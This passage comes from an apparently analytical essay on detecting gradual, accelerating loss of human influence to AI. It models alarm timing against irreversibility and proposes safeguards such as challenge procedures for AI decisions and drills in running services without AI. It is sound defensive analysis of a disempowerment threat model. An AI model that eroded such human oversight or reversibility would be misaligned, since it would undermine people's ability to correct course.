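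When the loss of human influence accelerates, the evidence of it also grows faster, which limits the harm to detection. The main problem is that acceleration leaves less time to respond after the alarm. Suppose the chart can detect the loss at 3 points and the loss becomes irreversible at 12, which is two doublings later. If the loss doubles every two years, four years remain for the response. If it doubles every six months, one year remains.

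If the loss grows exponentially, a given reduction in noise brings the alarm forward by a fixed number of doubling times. Halving the noise lets the chart detect a loss half as large, so the alarm comes one doubling time earlier. Using eight indicators instead of one brings it forward by 1.5 doubling times if their noise is independent, and by about 0.7 if the noise correlation is 0.3. These gains are worth having when the loss doubles every two years, but they amount to four to nine months when it doubles every six months.

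If the loss would become irreversible before an alarm, the agency can accept more false alarms, but this helps only to a limited extent. Allowing one false alarm every 25 years instead of every century shortens the labour-share delay from 29 quarters to 22 and raises the chance of a false alarm within ten years from 10% to 33%. The remaining option is to take measures that keep a reversal possible, without waiting for the chart to signal. For example, governments could fund staff who still know how to take the decisions themselves, or require people to make some decisions without AI. In Sahoo's simulation, formal ways to challenge AI decisions delay irreversibility from about 18 years to 25, and separate, protected funding for long-term institutions delays it to 38. These figures are only as reliable as the rates used to produce them, but the argument for such measures doesn't depend on the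 exact figures, because the measures lengthen the time available whether or not anyone detects the decline.

They also cost money every year, even when nothing is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a limit on AI costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. So it makes sense to adopt the cheap precautions now, such as regular drills in running a service without AI, and to start the expensive ones only after an alarm. If the time budget fails even for moderate rates of decline, more of the expensive ones should also start now.
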